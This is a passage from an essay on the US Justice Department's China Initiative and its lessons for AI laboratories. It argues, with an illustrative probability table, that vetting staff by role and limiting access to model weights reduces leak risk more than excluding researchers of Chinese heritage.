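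The department never published a full list of cases, so *MIT Technology Review* assembled its own in December 2021 and found 77 cases with more than 150 defendants. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and only about a quarter had been convicted. The low share of convictions is hard to interpret because many cases were still pending and some defendants were in China, beyond the reach of American police. The high share of defendants of Chinese heritage doesn't prove bias, since a programme about spying for China would be likely to involve many people with ties to the country. The failed disclosure cases are better evidence that prosecutors were looking in the wrong place.

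Matthew Olsen, the head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, ended the China Initiative in February 2022. He said he had seen no sign that prejudice had influenced the department's decisions, but that the initiative's name had helped create a harmful perception that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. Yu Xie and colleagues published a survey in 2023 of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, and about six in ten had thought about leaving the country. They may not have left, and the pandemic and worsening relations with China probably contributed. Even so, this is a lot of harm for a programme whose academic cases uncovered so little spying.

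The initiative was about prosecution, so it's only indirect evidence about hiring rules. But it suggests that when investigators look for connections to China, they find many, because a large share of American scientists have them, and that most of those connections are innocent.

### Vetting by role

A laboratory can instead base its checks on what each job would let someone take. Everyone who can copy the weights would answer the same questions about debts, undisclosed employers and relatives under a foreign government's control, whatever passport they hold. Feith, who wants a much tougher policy towards China, also recommends basing security on access, conduct and undisclosed affiliations, with protection for civil liberties.

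We can compare the two approaches using invented numbers. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers who all know its best training method, and 380 of them come from China. Each of those 380 has an independent 1 in 500 chance of passing the method to a spy service, and each of the other 620 has a 1 in 5,000 chance. We have no evidence for this tenfold difference and chose it to favour exclusion.

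| Policy | People who know the method | Chance that at least one passes it on |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 1,000 | 59% |
| Dismiss everyone from China | 620 | 12% |
| Tell only 30 people, 11 of them from China | 30 | 2.5% |
| Tell only 30 people, none of them from China | 30 | 0.6% |

Limiting access reduces the risk far more than dismissing the 380, and the laboratory keeps them all. The calculation optimistically assumes that nobody outside the 30 works out or overhears the method. But even if as many as 100 people learned it, in the same proportions, the chance of a leak would be about 8%, still lower than if the laboratory dismissed the 380.

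Vetting by role also makes it easier for a threatened employee to ask for help. If an official visits a researcher's parents in Wuhan and asks what their daughter works on, her employer needs to hear about it quickly, but she's unlikely to tell anyone if she expects to lose her job for having parents there. A laboratory could promise that reporting such a visit won't by itself end her career, and give her the name of someone to call who can bring in the FBI.

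The last row of the table is the best argument for some limit by nationality, because the limit would cut the remaining risk by three-quarters and move only 11 people to other work. Whether it is worth doing depends on the job. The 11 people who know a training method may include the person who invented it, and it would be absurd to keep her away from it. Looking after the weights requires care and reliability more than rare research talent, and under RAND's SL3 benchmark no more than 20 people can copy them. The government could reasonably require a security clearance, and therefore citizenship, for those few jobs without depriving a laboratory of many researchers, at least when the model has serious military uses.
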